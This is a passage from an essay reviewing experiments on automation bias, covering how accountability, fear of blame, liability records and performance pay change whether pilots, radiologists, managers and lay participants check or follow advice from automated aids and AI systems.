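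This explanation is probably partly right, but it doesn't fit well with two of the experiment's other findings. If nearly all of the pilots had felt as accountable as they could, their questionnaire answers would have varied little and could hardly have correlated with differences in checking. Some pilots evidently felt less accountable than others, and the prospect of an interview should have been able to make them feel more so. The second finding is that, among these same professional pilots, those with more experience showed more automation bias. A long career would presumably strengthen professional accountability, so if that feeling protected pilots, the veterans should have done better. They may have felt just as accountable as their juniors but learned over thousands of uneventful hours that the automation is nearly always right, in which case p, the chance of error in the checking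 rule, would have seemed tiny to them. Habits formed this way are hard to change with a few sentences before a flight.

The null result may also be due to the small sample. With twelve pilots in each group, for example, an experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' averages were about 1.2 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary). The standard deviation for omission errors in the crew experiment was 1.81, so the difference would have to be about 2.2 errors out of six. The students in that experiment made only 1.85 omission errors on average, so an experiment this small might have missed the effect even if accountability had prevented every one. Skitka's training about omission and commission errors cut commission errors by 1.25, a useful improvement, but two groups of twelve would have detected it only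 about two times in five. Pilots may vary less than students, which would make an effect easier to detect, but finding no significant effect in a small sample still does not show that accountability does not work on pilots.

Pilots' reports of their own sense of accountability are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers did not assign pilots to feel accountable. They found the link between accountability and checking afterwards, by comparing pilots who answered the questionnaire differently. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check a lot, with neither causing the other. The pilots also answered after flying, and someone who had just spent the flight cross-checking instruments could reasonably report a strong sense of accountability as a result. The same doubt applies to what Skitka's students said about off-loading responsibility to the aid.

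Pilots' memories of the flights were not entirely reliable, either. Mosier and colleagues describe "phantom memory" in the 1998 data, in which pilots remembered cues they had expected to see but that were not there. Such memories weaken any accountability that depends on an interview. A pilot who honestly remembers a confirming cue that was not there can give a good justification for following the aid, and an interviewer without a recording of the displays would have no reason to doubt it. Even if pilots do not foresee this, an interview that rarely catches unjustified actions gives them little reason to change how they act.

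The researchers found no significant difference in errors between the pilots who expected an interview and those who did not. Either the instructions hardly changed how accountable pilots felt, feeling more accountable did not itself reduce errors, or the sample was too small to show a benefit. Comparing the two groups' questionnaire answers would help to separate these explanations. If the answers were equal, the manipulation would have failed, and the experiment would provide little evidence about how accountability affects pilots. Mosier and colleagues do not give this comparison in their 2012 account.

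Other research with professionals also suggests caution about extending the students' results. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated advertising meeting with account, research and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead these professionals to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to. Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown is easy to meet in a laboratory, where students face an unfamiliar experimenter, but hard to meet at work, where professionals usually know a good deal about who will judge them and what those people want.

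For airlines, Mosier and colleagues recommend a culture that supports accountability for how pilots reach decisions, and enough training for pilots to know which indicators to check and where to find them. The training is justified separately, because even a pilot who feels accountable cannot make a useful check without knowing which display would reveal the fault. The case for changing the culture depends mostly on the questionnaire. It assumes that an airline can create a sense of accountability in pilots who lack it, and that those pilots will then check as much as the ones who already have it. The experiment tested neither assumption, and its one attempt to increase accountability from outside had no significant effect.

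## When accountability makes people check an aid and when it makes them follow it

Since the experiments with students and pilots, researchers have tested accountability with other tasks and aids. Some found that it reduced errors, as it had for the students. Others found that people who fear blame follow an aid more closely, even when its advice is poor.

### Accountable students in two other tasks

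In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. The aid was correct 60 percent of the time for some students and 80 percent for others, and some students in each group were held accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but among accountable students this difference disappeared.

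That suggests more checking because the poorer aid adds errors only when students accept its answers unchecked. If a student does so on a share f of the trials and judges the rest alone, an aid that is wrong on an extra 20 percent of trials adds f × 20 percentage points to the student's error rate. A student who accepts half of the answers unchecked therefore has an error rate 10 points higher with the poorer aid, while a student who accepts none does equally well with either. The accountable students' results look like the second case. But with only about 13 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points, so f may not have fallen to zero.

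It was also an easy test, because the aid erred on 40 percent of events. At that error rate, the five-second check from the earlier example is worthwhile once a miss costs about 3 pence, compared with 21 pence for the flight-task aid. Even mild embarrassment in front of a researcher could therefore be enough to make people check. It is unclear whether the same embarrassment would make anyone check an aid that is nearly always right.

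Wilkins suspected that earlier results depended on an authority figure in the room, and tried to remove that figure. Forty students each ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a software agent ran a second one. The students assigned doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients, and could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back at a similar rate. Half of the students read one extra line in their training slides saying that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The researcher told the other half that a hard drive had failed and no data were being collected, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make this believable. With both groups, the researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

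The students who expected an interview lent the agent 13.9 members of staff on average, compared with 9.25 in the other group. They treated fewer patients themselves (79.6 against 82.6), while the agent treated more (57.95 against 53.2). The combined totals did not differ significantly. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, apparently a later account of the same experiment, adds that the accountable students took longer to make decisions.

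A single line on a slide changed what the students did, but it did not make them check anything, because the agent gave no advice that could be wrong. The students seem to have guessed that an expert would ask more about cooperation than about their own tally. No expert was in the room, but the students expected to meet one. The experiment therefore suggests that an authority need not be present, but it does not show that no authority is needed.

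The manipulation check did not clarify whether the manipulation had worked. Wilkins asked the students how prepared they felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The accountable group averaged 5.55 and the other group 5.95, a difference that was not significant. Wilkins suggests that students who believed nobody was recording them felt confident because nothing could contradict their account. The question was also a poor measure of accountability, since a person can feel prepared for an interview that will never happen. Asking whether the students expected to explain themselves to anyone would have been more informative.

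### Why a reminder of responsibility can fail

It is easier for an employer to remind staff that they are responsible for their decisions than to interview them about each one. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a reminder on people who selected job applicants from a dashboard with AI recommendations. One group received general information about the system, a second learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues expected both the error warning and the responsibility reminder to increase verification. They relied on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that distinguishes careful, systematic thinking from quick judgments based on superficial cues.

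The warning about errors increased verification, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Participants who verified more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and people who are better at judging applicants may be more inclined to read their files.

In the checking rule, the warning raises p, the chance that the aid is wrong. The reminder is meant to raise L, the loss from a miss, but responsibility for a bad choice has no consequences for a participant if nobody will ask about it and the applicants are fictional. An expected interview, by contrast, gives people questions to prepare for. Participants in Tetlock's experiments thought harder when they had to anticipate objections from a listener, and telling people that the decision is theirs does not by itself give them a listener. It may also tell them nothing new, since most people who choose a job applicant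 already know that the choice is theirs.

This explanation draws on experiments with different tasks and participants, and none of them directly compared a reminder with an interview. A warning is also not always enough. The aided students in Skitka's flight task were warned too, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. However, they also had a joystick to attend to, whereas someone reading job applications can usually stop and check.

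### Agreement as a defence

People who feel solely responsible for a decision may want to share the responsibility, and an aid gives them a recommendation to point to if the decision turns out badly. Whether this makes following the aid safer for them depends on how much blame each kind of mistake brings.

Let s be a person's own estimate, after looking at the evidence, of the chance that the aid is wrong. Let F be the personal loss from following the aid when it is wrong, and O the personal loss from overriding it when it is right. Overriding is the safer choice for that person only if

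s × F > (1 − s) × O

which means that s must be greater than O ÷ (O + F). If both mistakes bring the same blame, the person should override the aid whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame, s must exceed 75 percent. If following the aid brings no blame at all (F = 0), no amount of doubt makes overriding safer. A check then has no personal value either, because its result would not change what the person does.

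Organisations create this imbalance when they ask staff to explain why they departed from an aid's advice but never why they followed it. Forecasters who must justify their adjustments in writing make fewer and smaller ones, according to a 2007 study by Fildes and Goodwin that Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch cite in *Managerial advice-taking*. This can be an improvement, since many adjustments are made on a whim, but it does harm when the aid's forecast is poor.

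Aschauer and colleagues asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to decide how many walking frames a company should produce in the coming year. Each manager received a deliberately poor sales forecast, supposedly from a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The researchers had produced the forecast themselves with a smoothing formula that does not suit a growing market. Managers whose final forecast was off by more than 10 percent would have to write at least 200 characters explaining the error to a board that doubted their competence. Some managers would owe no explanation if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it proved.

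With a human adviser, this exemption reduced the average adjustment from 5.05 to 2.76 percent. The average error of the final forecasts rose from 16.98 to 18.40 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The managers could earn up to €0.67 for accuracy on top of a fixed €1.25, and each percentage point of error cost them about 3 cents. On average, they therefore gave up only about 5 cents each for a better chance of avoiding a penalty that was also small, writing two sentences.

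With an AI adviser, the exemption did not have this effect. The average adjustment was 5.99 percent with it and 5.18 percent without it. This is odd because the exemption was identical for both advisers, so a manager who wanted only to escape the written explanation should have left the AI's forecast alone too. Aschauer and colleagues propose that managers doubt whether a superior would let them blame a machine. In support, they report that among managers with the exemption, those who felt more at ease interacting with the AI adjusted its forecast less (4.48 percent, against 6.85 percent for those less at ease).

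The contrast between the human and the AI just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Only 23 managers had both a human adviser and the exemption, compared with 43 who had a human adviser without it. The researchers had excluded 82 of the original 225 managers for failing comprehension questions. If they excluded a larger share of some groups than of others, the remaining managers may have differed between groups in more than their instructions.

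People who answer to someone else sometimes prefer an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online participants to estimate the value of a house they imagined owning. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, a private decision. Others would report it on a business loan application, where a lender might question it. After making a first estimate, each participant saw one from either an estate agent or a valuation algorithm, always 6 percent lower than their own, and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

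On average, participants who were deciding for themselves moved 53 percent of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, and those reporting to a lender moved 72 percent. Someone who first valued the house at $300,000 and then saw advice of $282,000 would therefore give a final answer of about $290,500 when deciding alone and $287,000 when reporting to a lender. When participants also learned that 90 percent of the adviser's estimates were accurate, they relied more on the estate agent in both situations, but more on the algorithm only when deciding for themselves. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10 percent of estimates that are wrong, and forgive a human for them more readily. Participants reporting to a lender may also have already relied on the algorithm too heavily for their reliance to rise much.

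A follow-up experiment with 101 people suggests that reporting favoured the algorithm because it seemed less biased. All participants were to report the value on a loan application. Of those whose stated goal was an objective estimate, 54 percent chose the algorithm as their adviser, while 63 percent of those whose goal was an accurate estimate chose the estate agent. Participants thought the human was more prone to bias and the algorithm more prone to error. An impartial source may be easier to defend to a sceptical lender, even if it is less accurate.

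Participants in the house experiment were under little pressure. They earned $1, and no loan officer existed. Their concern about justifying their use of the advice averaged 3.82 out of 7 when reporting and 3.44 when deciding for themselves. The researchers also did not score the advice as right or wrong, so the results show reliance but not necessarily overreliance.

Participants in the two studies had to defend themselves against different complaints, which may explain why fear of blame seemed to favour human advice in one and machine advice in the other. A manager accused of a bad forecast benefits from having someone else to blame, and a colleague is easier to blame than software. For a borrower suspected of inflating a house price, a figure from software is more useful because software has no motive to inflate it.

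### Disagreement on the record

Agreeing with an aid protects people from blame best when a record shows what the aid advised. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested this with radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided each time which patients needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions, the radiologists saw results they believed came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong. Before one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the program's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another, that the results would not be saved.

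The program wrongly marked eight healthy patients as abnormal. Radiologists recommended a needless scan for these patients in 86.0 percent of readings when they expected the results to stay on file, and in 80.5 percent when they did not. For four patients with cancer whom the program marked as normal, radiologists missed the cancer in 33.0 and 26.7 percent of readings, respectively, but that difference was not statistically significant. Without any AI result, they had recommended a needless scan in 51.4 percent of readings and missed the cancer in 2.7 percent, so the wrong results increased errors much more than the expected record did.

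Bernstein and his co-author Baird suggest that fear explains the extra agreement, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023). Baird says a radiologist may be right to override the AI a hundred times, but the one mistaken override is in the patient's file, where a lawyer can use it. The radiologists in every session believed that the researchers would compare their performance with their colleagues', so they already had a reason to be accurate, and the record added a reason to agree with the AI. No patient could sue over these readings, so a real file might have a stronger effect. The evidence is thin because it comes from five radiologists. The researchers dropped a sixth, who had partly seen through the cover story and had not noticed the instructions about saving the results.

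The fear seems to have some basis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of the jurors sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it.

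If these last two figures measured F and O, a radiologist concerned only with verdicts should override the AI when at least 60 percent sure that it is wrong. But the figures fit the formula only loosely, because both describe a missed bleed. A radiologist who wrongly follows an AI that reports a bleed raises a false alarm, which may bring less blame and so push the threshold higher. That would fit the X-ray experiment, where the record had its clearest effect on needless scans. Jurors also see a biased sample, because a radiologist who correctly overrules an AI has no injured patient and never appears in court.

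Agreement with an AI does not protect a doctor in every case. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, and 248 German physicians, to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had suffered harm. The AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. All three groups judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the advice was non-standard, it made no meaningful difference whether the doctor accepted it. The American results replicate a 2021 experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

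The Americans' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest that they were counting whether a doctor had the support of the AI, standard practice or both. A doctor who followed both scored 5.45, one who followed only the AI scored 5.16, one who followed only standard practice scored 5.03, and one who followed neither scored 4.74. German lay people rated doctors with one source of support about as low as those with none. If doctors expect such judgments, the AI should sway them most when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway.

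### What the audience will ask

People who must answer for wrong decisions of either kind have a reason to check the aid, because checking makes both kinds less likely. The students accountable for accuracy in the flight-task experiment of 2000 were in this position. People who must answer only for disagreeing with the aid, like Aschauer's managers with the exemption, have a reason to follow it and no reason to check it. The direction of the effect is therefore probably easier to predict from what the audience will ask than from how severe the audience is.

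The audience's beliefs about the aid also matter, because a reviewer who thinks it nearly infallible will see any override as reckless. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests that people blame radiologists for contradicting an AI partly because they overestimate its accuracy. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that mock jurors who learned the AI's error rates were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable. A hospital could therefore reduce O, the penalty for a mistaken override, by telling the people who judge its doctors how often the AI errs. That would make it safer for doctors to trust their own reading, whether or not it is more accurate than the AI's.

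A record lets the audience see a disagreement it would otherwise miss, which raises O, but it can also show how the person reached the decision. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a further experiment from Bernstein's group, gave 282 mock jurors a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist overruled it, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Some jurors were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible. Others were told that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. In the single-reading group, 74.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent in the double-reading group.

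AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the case, because the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the AI. Jurors may have thought that this radiologist brushed the AI's warning aside, while the one who read it twice had a considered opinion to weigh against the warning. Under either explanation, they judged the process as well as the outcome, as Lerner and Tetlock recommend audiences do. The experiment tested jurors, so it does not show whether radiologists who know about such verdicts read more carefully. A second reading also takes time, and Bernstein leaves each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth that time.

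Having to justify a decision does less to improve accuracy when the person justifying it cannot change it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes loan officers at a large German bank, whom researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. An AI system approved or rejected loans, and the officers could not override it but had to explain its decisions to customers. The system's explanations often puzzled them. In one example, the explanation given was an unstable financial situation, although the customer had a steady income and no open loans. Customers expected the officers to be experts, so many officers hid their confusion and gave familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when the system had used different rules. Customers noticed, and some moved to another bank.

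No published experiment appears to have compared process and outcome accountability among people who decide with an AI's advice. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered plans for related experiments that will measure how much weight people give to an AI's advice and how accurate their forecasts are. One experiment will separate the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The loan officers could not challenge the output, while the radiologists could but might expect trouble if they did so wrongly.

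## Performance pay and the use of good advice

Performance pay gives participants something to lose without involving an interviewer or a sceptical board. In the flight task, it might prompt a student to look at the gauge that contradicts the aid. But some aids give advice that the user cannot check, such as a prediction of a student's grades. If such an aid predicts better than its user, the user earns most by following it. Contrary to what one might expect, people paid for accuracy in two early experiments discovered this no sooner than people who were not.

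### Honours students and bond ratings

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which had won honours. Some participants also had a simple formula that gave the right answer 70 percent of the time. The researchers told them how accurate it was and warned them it would be hard to beat.

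*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 studies, reports that participants without performance pay were right 66 percent of the time, and those paid 10 cents a trial were right 63 percent. A table in the review gives different figures, labelled as a control group: 70 percent without performance pay, 64 percent with payment per trial, and 66 percent when the best of 16 people won a prize worth about $7 at 1997 prices. In both accounts, the paid participants used the formula less and did worse.

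The change in behaviour behind these figures was probably small. According to Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, the data were simulated so that any information outside the formula was random, which means that participants could not tell when the formula was wrong. Each time they overrode it, they swapped an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right for one with a 30 percent chance. If d is the share of students for whom a participant overrode the formula, then

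accuracy = 0.70 − 0.40 × d

An accuracy of 66 percent corresponds to overriding the formula for 2 of the 20 students, and an accuracy of 63 percent corresponds to overriding it for 3.5. If the 10 cents was for each correct answer, the extra 1.5 overrides cost a paid participant about 6 cents.

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found a similar pattern among auditors, who predicted which of four categories a company's bonds had been rated in. All of them had three measures of the company's financial performance, and some also had a decision aid, a score for each bond. Where there was performance pay, the best two of 51 people won about $121 each at 1997 prices. Camerer and Hogarth give the average number of correct ratings:

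| | No prize | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

The aid added 1.74 correct ratings for auditors with no prize to compete for, but only 0.46 for those with one. Feedback and a demand for written justification, a form of accountability, also raised the scores of auditors without the aid (to 5.55 and 5.31) and likewise reduced the aid's benefit.

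The fall from 6.38 to 6.04 is weak evidence by itself because it could easily be chance. Judging by how much individual scores varied, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32 even if each group had 51 members. The contrast between the two rows is more convincing. The prize clearly helped auditors who had to rely on their own judgment, but there was no sign that it helped those with the aid.

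### Effort spent trying to beat the rule

Camerer and Hogarth explain such results by separating effort from know-how. Pay increases effort, but effort improves performance only if people have skills that suit the task. In one experiment they review, people paid for each item they recalled from a list of accounting controls remembered 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee, because trying harder helps memory. By contrast, a formula can predict an outcome from a few numbers with little effort, and a 1989 review of nearly a hundred field studies found that formulas usually do this better than experts. People paid to try harder at such a task can do little except adjust the formula's answer or ignore it, and both usually make the prediction worse.

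The checking rule gives the same result. If participants have no information that would reveal the formula's errors, the chance q that a check finds an error is zero, so checking is not worthwhile however large the loss L is. Pay raises L, but a participant who responds by thinking harder about each student can only do harm.

Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly, however, so this mechanism is an interpretation of their results. Where there was a prize, another explanation is possible. Suppose that 15 people follow the formula for every student and so finish with the same score. If a sixteenth person does the same and a draw settles the tie, that person has a one in 16 chance of the prize. If the sixteenth person instead overrides the formula for one student, the chance of finishing alone at the top is 30 percent. The override lowers expected accuracy but makes winning almost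 five times as likely, so it is a sensible gamble rather than a misjudgment.

Ashton's results would fit this explanation. Among participants who had the aid, the prize nearly doubled the variance of the scores (from 1.85 to 3.35), as we would expect if people stopped following a shared rule and gambled. But gambling can't explain the whole paradox, because the participants whom Arkes and colleagues paid per trial had no reason to gamble, and they did no better than those competing for a prize.

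### Price estimates under three kinds of pay

The evidence long seemed to support the paradox. Neumann and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Samuels and Whitecotton as another case in which paid participants with a decision rule were less accurate. The largest test, *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. Its 1,489 participants, mostly in their twenties, estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from a photo, a description, review scores and a map. About a third received fixed pay, another third received individual performance pay based on their own accuracy, and the rest competed in a tournament.

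Within each pay scheme, about two thirds of participants received advice from an algorithm trained on real Vienna listings. They made a first estimate, saw the algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, as Aghazadeh and colleagues did with house valuations, and called this the weight of advice.

The algorithm was far better than the participants. When Greiner and colleagues used both the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate to predict the true price, the algorithm's received about 94 percent of the combined weight. A participant who wanted to be accurate should therefore have adopted its estimate almost entirely. Both kinds of performance pay moved people in that direction. The table shows how much higher the weight of advice was than under fixed pay, in percentage points,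 for participants whose advice came from an algorithm with no mention of human experts:

| | First apartment | Apartments 2–5 | Apartments 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual performance pay | 14.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Tournament pay | 4.5 (not significant) | 5.7 | 7.0 |

In the later rounds, a participant whose first estimate was €40 away from the algorithm's would thus have moved about €3.60 closer to it under individual performance pay than under fixed pay. The change was modest but lasted for the whole session. The tournament result is more surprising, because a competitor who copies the algorithm can't expect to beat others who also copy it. Perhaps few participants reasoned that way, or they assumed that their rivals would ignore the advice.

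The researchers told about half of the people who received advice that the algorithm also incorporated the judgment of five people who knew the Vienna property market. Under fixed pay, this description raised the weight of advice by 8.9 points for the first apartment and by about 5 points for the last five. Under individual performance pay, it made no difference to the first estimate. A reassuring description and a financial reason to be accurate may partly substitute for each other. The way the experts and the algorithm were said to have worked together seems not to matter. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people each read one of six versions of the description, and the average credibility rating was about 6 out of 10 for every version.

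Performance pay also increased effort, as the older explanation predicts. Among participants with advice, individual performance pay added about 6 seconds per apartment to the time spent on the first estimate, before the algorithm's figure appeared, but less than a second to the final one. The extra time did little to improve the accuracy of the first estimates. So participants put unproductive effort into their own judgment, as Camerer and Hogarth would predict, but then gave that judgment less weight. Working harder on a price may have shown them how little they knew, although the experiment did not test this.

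Individual performance pay raised the weight of advice by 8.1 points among participants whom the researchers classed as overconfident, and by 14.8 points among the others. The effect might have reversed in the overconfident group, because people who overrate their own skill should be the most tempted to beat an algorithm when money is at stake.

Relying more on the advice did not clearly improve estimates. Having the advice greatly reduced errors, but neither kind of pay reliably reduced them further. Tournament pay was associated with smaller errors for apartments 2 to 5 but not for later ones. Greiner and colleagues suspect that large differences between individuals hid a real benefit. When they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had given the advice the same weight, individual performance pay reduced errors significantly. This reduction was only about a sixteenth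 of the reduction from having the advice, so a benefit of that size would have been easy to miss.

Descriptions of the accuracy result have changed over time. In an early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues reported that financial incentives increased performance both with and without advice. A 2024 abstract by Greiner and colleagues mentions only more effort and reliance. The safest reading is that of the journal's editors, who write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* that incentives increased reliance without reducing performance.

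### Which differences could explain the reversal

Neumann and colleagues used a task like the one from 1986, but their result was closer to the one from 2026. They asked 171 people, mostly students, to predict the first-year grades of 20 applicants to a psychology degree, and of another 20 a month later. Participants saw each applicant's school grades, admission test score and personal statement, along with the prediction of a rule based on the grades and test score. Everyone received €9, and some could earn up to €5 more for accuracy. The predictions of those who could earn more were slightly closer to the rule's (p = 0.041).

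| Study | What people predicted | Performance pay | Use of the aid with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and colleagues | Honours, yes or no | 10 cents a trial, or a prize for the best of 16 | Fell |
| Ashton | Bond rating, four categories | Prizes for the best 2 of 51 | Aid brought less benefit |
| Neumann and colleagues | Grade on a ten-point scale | Up to €5, by closeness to the true grade | Rose slightly |
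| Greiner and colleagues | Nightly price | Individual accuracy, or a tournament | Rose |

The quality of the aid does not obviously distinguish the older experiments from the newer ones. In all four, the aid was more accurate than most of its users, and it was no closer to perfect in the newer ones. Neumann and colleagues gave participants a rule that explained only a quarter of the variation in grades, and told them so.

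The studies do differ in the type of answer they required. Participants answering a yes-or-no question could only accept or reject the formula's answer, whereas those estimating a price could move part of the way towards the algorithm's estimate. The formula for honours was also certain to be wrong about some students, so a participant who hoped for a perfect score had to reject its answer at least once, even though guessing all 20 answers at random would succeed only about once in a million attempts. Nobody expects to name the exact prices of ten apartments, so participants may have found the algorithm's pricing errors more tolerable.

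Some evidence suggests that the harshness of the scoring matters. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) had people learn to predict an outcome from two cues, and varied how severely they penalised deviations from the best decision. As Camerer and Hogarth summarise the first experiment, pay improved accuracy when the penalties were lenient but reduced it when they were exacting, because paid participants then experimented more. Neumann and colleagues used lenient scoring, paying in full for any prediction within half a grade point. But participants in the 1991 task had no aid to follow or reject, so it is only an analogy for the use of advice. A direct test would give people the same aid and the same pay, and vary only the scoring.

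Feedback is a weaker explanation. Showing people the true outcome after each prediction exposes every error an aid makes, and it usually leads them to use a decision rule less. But Neumann and colleagues showed all their participants the true grade each time, and pay still moved them towards the rule. The effect may also depend on whether the feedback exposes the aid's errors or the user's. According to the special issue's editors, Dargnies and colleagues gave managers feedback on their own hiring performance, and the share who delegated the decision to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 percent.

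Neumann and colleagues also tested whether the paradox depends on people not knowing how good the rule is. They expected pay to increase use of the rule among people who had watched a ten-minute video on why rules predict better than human judgment, and to reduce it among people who had not. They did not find this difference in behaviour. The video had a larger effect than the money. Among people who had not watched it, predictions fell short of the rule's accuracy by the same margin (a difference in correlation of 0.19) whether or not they could earn extra, so the slight increase in reliance brought no visible gain.

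Another possible explanation is that pay moves people away from whichever answer takes the least effort. In the honours task, that was the formula's answer. In the price task, participants had already committed to their own figure, so keeping it took the least effort. This would explain both results, and it would mean that the order in which people see the advice matters as much as the money. Neumann's experiment is evidence against this, since participants there could simply copy the rule and paid participants did so slightly more, but the effect was small and only just significant.

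There may also be little to explain. Camerer and Hogarth warned in 1999 that many studies in which pay hurt performance had methodological problems, and suggested that researchers start by trying to replicate them. Greiner and colleagues had 989 participants with advice, far more than the 16 or 51 people competing for a prize in the earlier experiments. People in the 2020s are also more used to algorithms than people in the 1980s were, but comparing experiments decades apart can't separate the effect of familiarity from other differences. On balance, the newer results are the better guide to estimates on a continuous scale. It is unclear whether pay still makes people reject a formula for yes-or-no predictions.

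How employers describe the pay may also matter. The special issue's editors report that in experiments by Bockstedt and Buckman, people preferred human help when good performance earned a reward, but became more open to help from an AI when poor performance was presented as a loss. Professionals may see an error more as a loss than as a missed bonus, which would make them more open to an AI's help.

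An auditor's error can lead to a lawsuit, a larger stake than any of these payments. Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997), in *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids*, studied how such consequences affect reliance when auditors plan their work. In *Auditors & Decision Aids*, an experiment with 118 audit practitioners, reliance on an aid's recommendations depended on the risk of litigation and on the risk that the client's internal controls would fail. The researchers were concerned that legal pressure might lead auditors to put an aid's recommendations ahead of their own judgment. An auditor under that pressure may follow an aid because it is accurate or because following it is easier to defend in court, and measuring reliance alone cannot show which reason applies. Greiner's participants had only accuracy as a reason. Their algorithm also deserved nearly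 all of the weight, so their greater reliance does not show that pay helps people notice when an aid is wrong.

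## Performance pay and the detection of wrong advice

Greiner's participants had little reason to look for their algorithm's errors. In other experiments, researchers have paid people for accuracy when the aid is often wrong and a careful person could notice the errors. Under the checking rule, such pay should make people check more and follow wrong advice less. Some of the results support that prediction, others show no change, and in one experiment, people who stood to earn more followed wrong advice more often.

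### Fifty cents a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. A person can engage with the task, by doing it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or can simply accept the answer. On this account, people weigh effort against benefit, much as in the checking rule, so paying them more for correct answers should reduce overreliance. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on biases that are hard to avoid, such as anchoring on the AI's suggestion.

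In the experiment that tested this prediction, 114 people looked at large mazes and chose which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Half of the participants also saw its proposed path highlighted, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Each participant earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

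Overreliance was lower with the 50-cent bonus than with the 1-cent bonus, by 0.93 (95 percent credible interval 0.41 to 1.46) on the statistical model's scale, which appears to be log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. Someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent would accept about 28 percent of them at 50 cents.

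The checking rule predicts a difference of this kind. Participants received a base payment of $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second, and the AI seems to have been wrong on a quarter of the mazes. A check that always reveals an error saves an average of 12.5 cents on a 50-cent maze, which is worth about 37 seconds of work at the base rate. On a 1-cent maze, it is worth less than one second. Participants checked more even though only about a quarter of the bonus money depended on it, since always agreeing with the AI would have earned the rest.

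Participants saw both pay rates, which may exaggerate the effect of pay. They could save effort for the mazes that paid well, whereas people who earn 50 cents throughout have no lower-paying mazes to neglect. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains relative to a reference point. The result shows that people shift effort towards more valuable decisions, but it is weaker evidence that a better-paid workforce checks more overall.

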